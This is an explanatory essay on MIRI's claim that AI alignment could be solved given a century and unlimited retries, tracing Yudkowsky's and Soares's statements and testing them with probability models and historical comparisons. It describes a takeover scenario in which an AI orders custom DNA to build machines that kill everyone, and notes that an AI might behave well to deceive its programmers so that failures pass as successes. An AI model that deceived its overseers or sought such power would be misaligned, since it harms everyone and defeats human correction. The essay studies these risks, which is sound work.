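# MIRI's claim that AI alignment could be solved with unlimited retries and decades of work

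## What MIRI's authors have said

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls himself a decision theorist, co-founded it in 2000 and is its best-known author. Its president, Nate Soares, previously worked at Microsoft and Google, and had been in the field for over a decade when the online magazine Persuasion interviewed him in 2025. That year he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the title suggests, they think that if anyone builds an AI much more capable than humans, with anything like present methods, every person on Earth will very probably die.

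In an essay, in interviews and in the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that ordinary science would solve AI alignment, given 50 to 100 years and unlimited failed attempts. *The concession* is a convenient label for this statement, though Yudkowsky offers it as a clarification of his claim. He and Soares believe that humanity has neither the decades nor the attempts, so they see no tension between the concession and their forecast. Judging whether they are right requires care with the wording, because Yudkowsky gives several of the key terms his own meaning.

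### Superintelligence and the prediction of extinction

Yudkowsky explained the basic ideas to a lay audience in February 2023 on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. In the *Full Transcript* of the interview, he defines a superintelligence as a system that can beat any human, and human civilisation as a whole, at every cognitive task. He distinguishes this from general intelligence, which is about breadth. Humans have more of it than chimpanzees, and ChatGPT had a little. He compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. People can predict that Stockfish will win without knowing which moves it will make, and if they think they see a better move, they are mistaken. A superintelligence would have that advantage over all of humanity in every field.

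Yudkowsky expects such a system to kill people because he thinks nobody knows how to choose what it will pursue. Developers train a neural network, the kind of program behind current chatbots, by adjusting a huge number of numerical values until its outputs improve. This shapes what the network does in the situations that training covers but does not settle what it will do elsewhere. He usually compares this to natural selection, which favoured only the spread of our ancestors' genes but produced people who use condoms. On his account, an AI that training left with a similarly unforeseen aim would kill people because it had other uses for the matter they are made of and the farms that feed them, not out of hostility.

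Yudkowsky usually describes an AI system that orders custom-made DNA by e-mail and pays an unwitting person to mix the products, creating microscopic machines that kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this plan as a lower bound on what a smarter system could devise, since a mind no smarter than his own could think of it.

### A low bar for a very powerful AI

Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue what its builders intend. Researchers set very different standards for it, from safely performing a single task to fully grasping human values, so a claim that alignment is solvable means little until the speaker specifies a standard. Yudkowsky has long used a low one. In an interview published by MIRI as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he described his subject as the theory of making advanced AIs that "do a particular thing and don't destroy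 the world as a side-effect". On the Bankless podcast in 2023, he gave the example of producing a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells. The task requires an AI that can invent new technology, since nobody can now build a strawberry cell by cell, but it involves no moral subtlety. Yudkowsky's point was that people do not know how to get even this done without disaster.

The most exact version of the claim is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2022 as a numbered list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. In point −2, one of three preliminary points, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out some decisive feat of engineering with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He says he no longer cares what method achieves this, and that "if there are any survivors, you solved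 alignment". He does not ask for a proof of alignment, an AI with exactly human values, an AI that settles moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, or certainty that no catastrophe will follow.

That passage contains two different thresholds. An AI with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone fails the first, a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but it arguably passes the looser one at the end of the point, a significant chance of any survivors. Yudkowsky treats the difference as unimportant because he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting away from near-certain extinction, and that a team that did so could probably bring the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort. He does not argue for this guess in the point itself, and readers who doubt it have reason to keep the two thresholds separate when asking what a century of work would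 achieve.

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for the AI's values and a very high one for its abilities. He requires a system that can perform what he calls a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. He estimates that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five other developers will have it too, and a weak, harmless AI would not stop them. His usual example of the power required is a system that could burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, though he says he does not advocate doing this and uses it only to show the level of ability. So when he says that alignment is too hard for the present generation, he means building a machine that could remake the world and does not kill the people in it. He does not dispute that companies can make a chatbot polite or an assistant useful.

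### Tries and retries

Item 3 of *AGI Ruin* introduces the other term, the first critical try, which is the first time anyone runs an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence. Dangerous here means that an unaligned system would kill everybody and leave nobody to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that can design molecular machinery and has permission to build it; one that can design such machinery, reach the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble the parts; and one that can break into enough computers to build a successor smarter than itself. Because these examples depend on what the system can do, not on what its developers intended, a laboratory could reach this point without planning to. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from earlier work on weaker systems, but he does not count that work among the tries.

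A retry is another attempt after a failure that people survived, noticed and learned from. Yudkowsky stresses survival. Noticing also matters, because people cannot correct a fault they have not seen, and a clever system with bad aims would have reason to hide them.

Since a failure at the dangerous level leaves no survivors, Yudkowsky has to invent a way for people to try again. In item 3 he uses time travel: each time an AGI destroyed all the galaxies, people would "go back in time four years and try again". On Bankless he gave no mechanism and told it as a dark joke, in which the first team of optimists destroys the world, people remark that the problem must be harder than it looked, and another team tries something else. In both versions, researchers learn from each catastrophe without suffering its consequences. If each round took about four years, a century would allow some 25 attempts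 and half a century about a dozen, so "unlimited" need not mean a vast number. Yudkowsky does not make this calculation, and he may have chosen four years for no special reason.

### The statements from 2021 to 2026

In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky debated his views with other researchers, and MIRI collected the logs as the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. In an exchange dated 6 to 14 November, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, summarised him as saying that people should expect an existential catastrophe unless they found a way to constrain the goals of an AI's plans. Yudkowsky objected that he did not go around ruling out large parts of the space of possible solutions, and proposed instead that people should expect a catastrophe "by default". Like his later concession, this correction was meant to present his view as a forecast about the current course,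 not a proof about what can be done. In that autumn's exchanges he also estimated that, in the best case, a few developers would hold AGI for between three months and two years before too many others had it.

*AGI Ruin*, seven months later, pairs a number of years with unlimited retries. Yudkowsky opens point −1 by saying that none of his argument concerns anything "being impossible in principle". He then imagines that we get a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. With it, he says, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this account, construction is quick, but finding out which ideas work on a real superintelligence takes the century. The textbook would give us the results of all the failures along the way without our having to go through them. Yudkowsky also assumes that the answers,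 once found, will be simple, like the plain mathematical function that replaced a more fragile one inside neural networks after decades of use. That example is his only defense of the assumption in point −1.

Yudkowsky also gives a condition under which people might write the textbook themselves. He does not claim that any difficulty on his list is impossible, even for "merely human science and engineering", "if we had 100 years to solve it using unlimited retries". Strictly read, this does not predict that anyone would solve the problem. He does make that prediction in item 3 of the same document, where he says that with unlimited retries "we would in a hundred years figure out which bright ideas actually worked". In item 4 he considers the two conditions separately. A time limit with unlimited safe retries, or a single try with unlimited time, would each be a terrifying challenge by historical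 standards, and he thinks humanity faces both restrictions at once.

The shortest version of the claim is from the Bankless interview of February 2023: "We could figure out how to align AI in 50 years given unlimited retries." That was half the figure from eight months earlier, but Yudkowsky gave no sign that he had revised an estimate. Later in the same answer he said about 70 years, because he had begun comparing the problem with the history of AI research since the mid-1950s. Elsewhere in the interview he made a stronger claim than in 2022 about whether alignment is possible in principle. He told the hosts that the possible minds include some as kind as humans and some kinder and more trustworthy than any human, and that people lack a way to pick one out.

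He returned to the subject the following month in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to TwinMind's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a machine-written summary and so only a rough guide to his words, he contrasted a critical first attempt with normal science, in which researchers learn from failures over decades. The summary also lists an estimate that if half of today's physicists took up the question, they might understand transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, in 30 or 40 years. This figure is easy to confuse with the concession, but it covers only understanding how one kind of AI works inside, while Yudkowsky's 50 and 100 years concern the larger job of making a superintelligence safe.

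In a TED talk in April 2023, Yudkowsky left out the number of years. He told the audience that he was not calling the alignment of superintelligence unsolvable in principle, and that he expected people could work it out with "unlimited time and unlimited retries", which he said the usual process of science takes for granted. This is the weakest of his formulations, since someone who believed that alignment would take a thousand years could agree with it. It is also the one that most closely connects the two halves of his view, because he went straight on to explain that nobody learns from a mistake that has killed everyone, and that a six-month moratorium would not close the gap.

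Two and a half years later, the concession became part of the public case MIRI makes with its book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, on the page *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "probably wouldn't have much trouble" with the problem given "a hundred years and unlimited retries". With three hundred years but no retries, they expect people to settle on a wrong answer. The 2022 version also gave a hundred years, but its wording was less relaxed. MIRI had not changed the page's wording by March 2026.

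In his interviews about the book, Soares emphasizes the lack of retries much more than the lack of time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, described its podcast episode with him as covering why alignment is "currently nearly impossible" and why people get no retries with superintelligence. The quoted phrase comes from the description and may not be his, but "currently" is consistent with everything above. According to Podcasts Distilled's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, a machine summary of another of his interviews, Soares rejects a Manhattan Project for AI safety, a single large and well-funded research effort, because it would have to learn by trial and error and early theories are likely to be flawed. According to a similar summary of Yudkowsky's appearance on Modern Wisdom, alignment is solvable in theory given unlimited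 retries, and AI capabilities are growing far faster than alignment research.

MIRI's other spokespeople also think that solving alignment would be worthwhile. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer and control in the right way might bring abundance and flourishing on a scale not otherwise possible. This suggests that MIRI does not consider alignment impossible.

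| Date | Author and place | Years | On retries | On possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin*, point −1 | 100 | Unlimited | Does not claim impossibility, in principle or for human science |
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin*, item 3 | 100 | Unlimited, going back four years after each failure | Predicts that people would find what works |
| February 2023 | Yudkowsky, Bankless interview, *Full Transcript* | 50, then about 70 | Unlimited and free | People could do it; kind minds exist in principle |
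| April 2023 | Yudkowsky, TED talk | Unlimited | Unlimited | Not unsolvable in principle; he expects that people could do it |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 100 | Unlimited | Probably not much trouble |

### How much weight the wording can bear

In every version across three years, Yudkowsky allows unlimited retries, but the time he allows varies from 50 years to a hundred to no limit, sometimes within a single answer. This suggests that he considers the retries the more important condition and mentions the years as a reminder that science is slow even when it is allowed to fail. In item 3, he likewise attributes most of the lethality to the need to get things right the first time. Summarizing the concession as "alignment takes 50 years" therefore leaves out the more important condition.

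MIRI's standard for solving alignment may have changed between 2022 and 2025. *AGI Ruin* uses a weak sense of alignment immediately before it mentions the hundred years, so the natural reading is that a century of retries would yield a very powerful AI that probably leaves most people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares do not restate that standard in the book's supplement. They write of a theory of intelligence, of how AIs change as they grow smarter, and of how to point them "in an ultimately stable way", which sounds a good deal more demanding than leaving some survivors. They may mean the same thing by it, since a superintelligence whose aims drifted would be dangerous however well it began. But accepting the claim in its 2022 sense does not commit a critic to the 2025 sense.

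Yudkowsky and Soares do not derive any of the figures. The closest either comes to an argument for a number is Yudkowsky's comparison, on Bankless, with the history of AI, which he made after he had already said 50. Neither specifies how many researchers would be working, how good they would be, or how long each round of failure and repair would last, and an actual estimate would depend heavily on all of these. The gap is not unique to MIRI. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *what do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, complains that researchers typically assert in one confident sentence that alignment is solvable, and sometimes back this with a loose analogy. The years in the concession are best read as an order of magnitude, several decades to a century, based on other hard scientific problems. That is much longer than the months or few years Yudkowsky thinks developers will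 have.

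## How repeated failure would solve the problem

Yudkowsky's figure of 50 or 100 years comes from his view of how sciences mature. He explained it on Bankless when the hosts asked why other intelligent people in the field were less alarmed than he was. According to the *Full Transcript*, he answered that people new to a problem do not know why it will be hard, so they imagine easy solutions. As these fail, and then their other clever ideas fail too, they grow more pessimistic and start to understand the difficulty. He thinks the more hopeful alignment researchers are still at the beginning of this process. In most fields he would not mind, because researchers would learn from their failures.

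### From the first optimists to an aligned AI

Yudkowsky then applied this cycle to alignment in a dark joke about teams of optimists who destroy the world one after another. After the second disaster, people begin to suspect that alignment is a thorny subject, like computer security, and ask what went wrong. They first learn that a system optimised for one thing can come to want another, a lesson Yudkowsky draws from natural selection and considers very basic. This leads them to question whether gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, can do the job, and whether they should be building AIs out of numbers that nobody understands. They consider a different methodology. Fifty years after the start, they have an aligned AGI.

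Yudkowsky's account describes two attempts that destroy the world, one diagnosis and a possible change of method, then skips several decades. He could hardly have described those decades, since anyone who knew the later failures and the final answer would not need the retries.

Each round has six steps: people build a system, it fails, they survive, they notice the failure, they work out its cause, and they build again with that knowledge. A mechanic repairing an engine can go through all six in an afternoon. Yudkowsky thinks people would not survive a failure with a superintelligence, so in his story they survive by magic. In his usual scenario everyone dies in the same second, which leaves nobody to inspect the machine. The magic must therefore also let people remember the previous round and give them some record of what the AI did and how it worked inside. If the rewind erased their memories,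 they would repeat the same mistake forever.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers have suggested a version without time travel. An AI kills a million people, the survivors switch it off and repair it, it kills another million, and they continue until it stops killing. This keeps all six steps within ordinary physics. It also assumes that people can switch the AI off, which Yudkowsky denies would be possible in the real case.

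In either version, researchers would learn from a system at full strength, which matters because Yudkowsky expects many faults to stay hidden until then. In the list he wrote for MIRI, he says a problem may not show up at safe levels of intelligence, or may return after a first patch has suppressed it. His example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. If one guesses that this problem is about average in how early it appears, then roughly half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after it. With unlimited retries, researchers could study those later problems as they appeared.

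### The arithmetic of retries

A simple model shows how much success depends on learning from failed attempts. Its numbers are invented for illustration, since neither Yudkowsky nor Soares gives a chance of success per attempt. It assumes that humanity makes 25 attempts in a century, at Yudkowsky's interval of four years, and that the first has a 1 percent chance of success.

If people learn nothing from their failures, every later attempt also has a 1 percent chance of success. The chance that all 25 attempts fail is 0.99^25, or about 78 percent, which leaves about a 22 percent chance that at least one succeeds. People would need 69 attempts, or about 276 years, to have an even chance of at least one success.

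Now suppose that each failure, once diagnosed, adds one percentage point to the next attempt's chance of success. The second attempt has a 2 percent chance, the third 3 percent, and the last 25 percent. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × ... × 0.75, or about 3 percent, so the chance of success within the century is about 97 percent. Within the first 50 years, which allow 12 attempts, it is 56 percent, against 11 percent without learning. Success within the century is still more likely than not if learning is slower, with a chance of 84 percent at half a point per failure and 64 percent at a quarter of a point.

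The first attempt has a 1 percent chance of success in each of these cases. A civilisation could therefore be almost certain to solve the problem within a century and still be almost certain to fail the first time. This is why Yudkowsky can be hopeful about an imagined century of retries but despair of the actual situation.

Under this model, the number of years also seems to matter more than Yudkowsky's casual treatment of it implies. If each attempt has some fixed chance of success, however small, people with unlimited time and attempts will eventually succeed even if they learn nothing. The TED version, which sets no limit on time, therefore claims little more than that a solution exists and that people could stumble on it. The prediction becomes informative when Yudkowsky adds that 50 or 100 years would be enough, because people would have time for only a few attempts and would need to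 learn a good deal from each.

A failure is also evidence that the problem is hard, which this model leaves out. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses this effect to forecast AGI. It treats each year of AI research as a trial and estimates the chance of success given only that every trial so far has failed. In the version Davidson favours, if the first trial has a 1 in 100 chance, the next has a 1 in 101 chance after one failure, 1 in 102 after two, and so on. Applied to the 25 attempts at alignment, this rule gives a 20 percent chance of success in the century, slightly less than if the chance had stayed at 1 percent for every attempt.

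Under Davidson's rule, each failure lowers the estimated chance of success, while in Yudkowsky's story it raises the actual chance. Both effects can operate at once, since after ten failed attempts researchers would know much more about alignment but would also have reason to think it harder. Accepting the concession means believing that the added knowledge would outweigh this evidence of difficulty. Davidson argues that his framework gives sensible forecasts even though research does not really consist of separate trials with a fixed chance of success. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of his approach, disagrees, arguing that no clear-cut event counts as the first trial and that such an event would have no sensible probability. The same objection applies to the retry model, whose 1 percent figure is arbitrary, so the model can show how retries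 and learning combine but not how likely success is.

### Failures that pass for successes

People can learn from a failure only if they recognise it. A critic of the Bankless remark objected that Yudkowsky had passed over this condition, and that it contains most of the difficulty. Suppose that something outside the universe rewinds history after each failure, using a fixed rule for what counts as one. If the rule is that more than a billion people die against their will on a single day, the rewinding may stop at a history where a plague takes several years to kill everyone. If the rule is that Yudkowsky dislikes the result, it may stop at one where he died too quickly to dislike it. The rewinding stops at any history that passes the test, good or bad. The critic argued that anyone who could write down the right test would already have done the hardest part of alignment, which is to say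 what people want from the AI.

The retry model can include this objection. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let *f* be the chance that a failed attempt passes for a success. An attempt can then end in three ways:

- It succeeds, with probability *p*, and people stop.
- It fails and nobody notices, with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, and people stop.
- It fails and people notice, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), and they try again.

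People try again after every failure they recognise, so they stop only when an attempt succeeds or when they mistake a failure for a success. The chance that the first apparent success is real is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *f* is the chance that people miss a failure. If *p* is 5 percent and *f* is 10 percent, the apparent success is real only 34 percent of the time. If *f* falls to 1 percent, it is real 84 percent of the time. The formula does not include the number of attempts, so unlimited retries do not improve these odds. As a rough rule, for the apparent success to be more likely real than not, people must miss failures at a lower rate than they succeed, which is hard when successes are rare.

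Learning helps, because it brings a real success sooner and leaves fewer failures to overlook. But the century of 25 attempts becomes much less reassuring once people can make this mistake:

| Chance of success per attempt | Share of failures that people miss | Chance that the century ends in real success |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 percent | None | 22 percent |
| Rises one point after each failure | None | 97 percent |
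| Rises one point after each failure | 1 percent | 87 percent |
| Rises one point after each failure | 10 percent | 37 percent |

In the last case, people have a 63 percent chance of stopping at a failure that they have mistaken for a success.

The model treats missed failures as random oversights, but the real risk could be worse. An AI that deceives its programmers would try to pass the test. Developers might also patch a fault's visible symptom without fixing its cause. In the model's terms, they would then have raised *f* while believing they had raised *p*, and each round of repairs would make the next failure harder to see.

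How damaging the objection is depends on what counts as success. In the weak sense of alignment from 2022, an attempt succeeds if the AI does its task and people survive, and everyone's death would be hard to miss. In Yudkowsky's time-travel version, history rewinds whenever an AGI destroys the galaxies, so a slow plague followed by the conquest of space would trigger a rewind, but a world of living, miserable people would not. If success means an AI whose aims stay good forever, as the book's supplement seems to require, people might have to watch it for a very long time, because an AI whose aims drifted over several decades would pass any four-year test.

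Several readers defended Yudkowsky. One argued that he had deliberately described an impossible situation to contrast ordinary science with work on superintelligence, so it did not matter how the rewind worked. This fairly explains why he made the remark, but he also predicts what people would achieve in that situation, and the prediction depends on how they recognise failure. Another defender imagined friendly aliens who confine every dangerous AI and show humanity a simulation of what it would have done. The critic answered that this only moves the problem to the aliens, who must already be sound judges of what counts as harm. He answered similarly that, in the version where the AI kills a million people at a time, people would keep repairing it until it killed 999,999, or whatever number was just too low to make them intervene.

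A more modest suggestion was to list conservative conditions instead of defining a good future, such as people remaining in charge and the world staying fairly close to the present one. These would be easier to check than happiness or justice, and would rule out many of the critic's examples. The critic did not think they would be enough, because an AI that applied them strictly might freeze the world as it is. He was less pessimistic about the engineering, and thought that if someone supplied the right goal, keeping it stable while the AI improved itself might be merely a very hard mathematical problem.

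### Years of trial and error as a measure of difficulty

One defender proposed reading the 50 years as a measure of difficulty, defined as roughly how many years of trial and error humanity would need to solve a scientific problem if people considered it important. Yudkowsky would then be saying that alignment has a difficulty of about 50, similar to other hard problems that people have solved. On this reading, he doesn't find the comparison reassuring because people solved those problems by trial and error, which he thinks they cannot use on alignment. The critic accepted that this made sense of the remark.

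The proposal explains why Yudkowsky can concede so much without weakening his forecast. However, years are a poor measure of trial and error, because the same number of years can allow very different amounts of learning. A researcher testing a small neural network can run dozens of trials in a day, whereas rewinding four years at a time allows 25 attempts in a century. People might learn less from those attempts than a century suggests, since a machine-learning researcher can easily use up 25 attempts in finding settings that work. On the other hand, each of the 25 would be a full-scale test with the whole world's attention on the result. Item 4 of Yudkowsky's list describes a more generous case, unlimited safe retries with "rapid experimentation on the full-powered system". People with that power could run thousands of attempts in 50 years, which makes the prediction that they would succeed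 easier to believe.

### Evidence from the history of AI

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence is AI itself. In 1955 a group of researchers proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College, held the following summer, that most historians treat as the start of the field. Their proposal, which Davidson quotes, assumed that a machine could be made to simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Yudkowsky said from memory that the group expected ten researchers to make substantial progress in two months. His figure of about 70 years for alignment is the time from that proposal to ChatGPT, which could do the sort of thing the researchers had wanted.

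The example fits the first part of his story well, since clever people underestimated a problem by a very large factor, failed in public many times, and left behind a field that eventually succeeded. It is weaker support for how long success would take. Yudkowsky chose AI after it had succeeded, and a survey of fields that began with similar confidence would have to include those that have not yet succeeded. AI also didn't advance through failure and diagnosis alone. Computers became enormously more powerful over the same decades, for reasons that owed little to AI researchers, and Davidson's estimates suggest how much this might matter. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 percent when he counts each year as a trial, and 15 percent when he instead counts growth in the computation used to train AI systems. Alignment might benefit from faster computers too, but nobody has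 shown that it would benefit as much, and Yudkowsky thinks that they mainly make the danger arrive sooner.

The comparison also ends with an unreliable technology. In the same interview, Yudkowsky said the technology behind ChatGPT was good for applications where it works 80 percent of the time, but not for those that need 99.999 percent. An 80 percent chance of survival would be a triumph by his weak standard of alignment, but relying on such a machine would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard. Seventy years of alignment work that only reached the level of ChatGPT in 2023 would therefore have finished only part of the job.

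Yudkowsky's example of a simple answer in *AGI Ruin* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It is an activation function, a small formula that each unit in a neural network applies to its input before passing it on. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. To train a network, the computer works backwards from the error at the output and multiplies by the slope of this curve at every layer. The sigmoid's slope is never more than one quarter, so after ten layers the signal has shrunk by a factor of at least four to the tenth power, about a million, unless other parts of the network make up for it. The early layers then barely learn. The ReLU is much simpler. It returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is one wherever it is active, and the signal doesn't shrink as it passes through.

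Yudkowsky writes that researchers took decades to discover the ReLU as well as to popularise it, but Kunihiko Fukushima used units of this kind in a model of vision in 1969, long before they became standard around 2010. Researchers found out that the idea mattered only once they could train deep networks on a large scale. This arguably helps his case for retries, because people who already had a good idea still needed many experiments to recognise it. It gives less support to his hope that the final textbook would be short, since most published designs for large language models have moved to smoother and slightly more complicated relatives of the ReLU. The ReLU is also a single example, and many other methods in the field never became simple.

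Yudkowsky's critics have a counterexample in the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a method for producing realistic images. A GAN trains two networks against each other. One makes images, and the other estimates the probability that each image is real. GANs have a reputation for being hard to train, but they worked on the first try. In an exchange with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher more hopeful than he is, Yudkowsky had assumed that they could not have. Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs in 2014, described the first attempt in an interview with Peter Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*. He came home from a farewell party where fellow students had told him the idea would be too hard to train, wrote the program, and had recognisable handwritten digits within about an hour.

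Yudkowsky was wrong about this, and his critics reasonably take it as a sign that he overestimates how hard things are. But the first GAN worked at once partly because Goodfellow had already been through many failures with similar programs. He told Bauman that he had been "incredibly lucky", because researchers often have to try dozens of combinations of settings before they get anything reasonable, and he had copied his settings and most of his code from an earlier project. He and his colleagues had also spent years on programs that generate images, including an older type, the Boltzmann machine, which took a lot of work to get to draw a legible digit. Whether the GAN counts as a first try depends on where one starts counting, which is also the commenter's objection to Davidson's trials.

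GANs also show how a failure can go unrecognised. Researchers later found that a GAN could produce very convincing pictures while leaving out whole categories of the images it had trained on. Someone who judged the pictures one at a time would see nothing wrong. The mistake did little harm, and other researchers had plenty of time to find it. Goodfellow says that image generation eventually moved on to methods that avoid the difficulty of training two networks at once.

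Repeated failure can also teach the wrong lesson. Before deep learning succeeded, many machine learning theorists expected very large networks to memorise their training data and perform badly on anything new. They were mistaken, even though they had theory and long experience to support their view. This does not show that Yudkowsky's pessimism is mistaken. But in his story, researchers always understand the problem better after a failure, while real researchers sometimes spend years avoiding the approach that would have worked.

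Yudkowsky's own comparison of alignment to computer security is perhaps the most troubling one for this claim. Security researchers have had decades of retries, and they have an advantage because a successful break-in usually proves that the system had a flaw. Alignment researchers often cannot agree on whether an experiment has exposed a serious fault. Yet computer security remains unsolved. Security researchers have learned a great deal from their failures, but so have attackers, and the systems they defend keep changing. If alignment resembles security as closely as Yudkowsky says, a century of retries might produce great expertise without solving the problem. This objection is weaker under his low bar for success, which is one system that does a decisive task without killing everyone, because that system's alignment needs to hold only once.

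### How long other hard problems have taken

Single examples can support almost any estimate of how long a problem takes, so a larger sample is useful. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page by Asya Bergal from the forecasting project AI Impacts, estimates how long mathematicians take to settle a conjecture, a statement proposed but not proved. The project collected the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when they were posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. It used a statistical method that medical researchers use for survival times, which accounts for conjectures that are still open as a medical study accounts for patients who are still alive.

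The share of conjectures still unresolved follows a curve that halves about every 117 years. On that curve, mathematicians settle 26 percent within 50 years and 45 percent within 100. The page lists reasons for caution. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved and remember recently solved ones too well, and the hardest may become famous because they are hard. The curve's estimates for the longest times also depend on very few cases.

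The number of open conjectures halves at a constant rate, so each one has about a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved in any given year, however long people have worked on it. This looks like the version of the retry model in which nobody learns anything, but it could also be consistent with learning. Easy conjectures are resolved early, so without learning the rate should fall as the remaining problems become harder on average. Mathematicians may be making progress on the hard problems at a pace that happens to offset this. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

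Davidson's report offers another rough comparison. He estimates the chance of success in the first year of AGI research by looking at classes of technology, such as ambitious but feasible projects that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to complete. His range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per year, with a central value of 1 in 300, and he admits that the choice is highly subjective. He does not apply these figures to alignment, but the table shows the chances that would result, along with the conjectures and the illustrative model with learning.

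| Basis | Solved within 50 years | Solved within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical conjectures, Bergal's curve | 26 percent | 45 percent |
| Davidson's rule, starting at 1 in 100 per year | 34 percent | 50 percent |
| Davidson's rule, starting at 1 in 300 per year | 14 percent | 25 percent |
| Davidson's rule, starting at 1 in 1,000 per year | 5 percent | 9 percent |
| Illustrative retry model with learning | 56 percent | 97 percent |

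Mathematicians and engineers already have the retries that Yudkowsky wants for alignment, since a failed proof kills nobody. Their record is therefore a fair test of what people can achieve in a century when failure is harmless, and it suggests that the chance of success is somewhere between small and even. Yudkowsky and Soares sound much more confident when they write that humanity probably would not have much trouble solving alignment under those conditions.

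They could reply that the comparison is too harsh. Only a handful of specialists work on most famous conjectures at any time, whereas a world that had seen an AI destroy it would presumably put its best scientists on the problem. Davidson's estimates for AGI rise by a factor of two to four when he counts researchers or computation instead of calendar years. Engineers could also experiment on an AI, which mathematicians cannot do with a conjecture. These are good reasons to expect better than the base rate, but they do not establish a figure. An estimate of a 60 percent chance of success within a century would be at least as well supported as an estimate of 97 percent.

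The conjecture data may also be going out of date, since Bergal's curve describes human mathematicians up to 2020. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, a then-unreleased model, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told the magazine that such models are dramatically changing mathematical research. If AI systems go on solving old problems at this rate, the next version of the curve will be steeper, and a difficulty of 50 years will apply only to people working without AI.

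## What the concession leaves of the case for doom

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people with a century and unlimited retries would solve alignment, their forecast of extinction depends on what would happen to people who lack the time, the retries, or both.

### Time and retries considered separately

In item 4 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky considers a lack of time and a lack of retries separately. He and Soares return to the case of having time but no retries in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Together with the concession and the forecast, these passages cover all four combinations of having or lacking time and retries.

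| | Ample time | Little time |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited retries | Probably not much trouble (supplement, for a hundred years) | A severe threat to humanity (item 4) |
| No retries | A severe threat to humanity (item 4); very likely a wrong answer even after three hundred years (supplement) | Very probably extinction, which is how MIRI sees the actual situation |

In item 4, Yudkowsky does not estimate people's chances in either case. With retries and a deadline, the chances would depend on how long each retry took. Other developers would catch up with the leader in about two years. If every failure used up four years, as in his time-travel story, people would have no second attempt in that time, but a team that ran one trial a day would have about 700 attempts. Item 4 describes quick retries like these, so the case with a deadline looks more hopeful than he makes it sound.

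Yudkowsky and Soares are more definite about people who have time but no retries. They expect that even with three hundred years, three times as long as in the concession, such people would settle on a wrong theory unless they could watch an AI become radically smarter "a few times". On this account, a few retries would help more than two extra centuries. The phrase also suggests that a handful of full-scale trials would be enough, far fewer than the 25 that a century of four-year rewinds would allow.

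Neither author has made a matching prediction about three years with unlimited retries, but Yudkowsky clearly considers the lack of retries decisive, since he attributes practically all of the lethality to the first critical try in item 3. He adds that no authority can give people a list of what they must get right on that try. Time matters to him mainly because it limits what people can learn before that try.

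The remark about three hundred years also assumes that lessons from weaker AIs would not carry over to a superintelligence, because even without retries, researchers could spend all three centuries building and testing weaker AIs. The remark raises a problem for MIRI's proposed moratorium as well, since a pause of several decades would give researchers more time but no retries.

### The Earth-centred consensus

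Yudkowsky and Soares support their remark with a story from astronomy. By 500 CE, they write, the global community had settled on the theory that the Sun goes around the Earth. Scientists largely rejected Copernicus's rival theory when they considered it, and changed their minds only after Galileo's telescope revealed moons circling Jupiter. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that scientists often agree on a wrong theory and keep it until the evidence forces them to give it up, and that with a superintelligence, no one would survive finding out that the theory was wrong.

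The story is right in outline but leaves out a good deal. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, from the second century, dominated European and Islamic astronomy for more than a thousand years. But Copernicus published in 1543, a millennium after the date that opens the story. The ancient astronomer who proposed a Sun-centred system was Aristarchus of Samos, in the third century BCE, and he persuaded few others.

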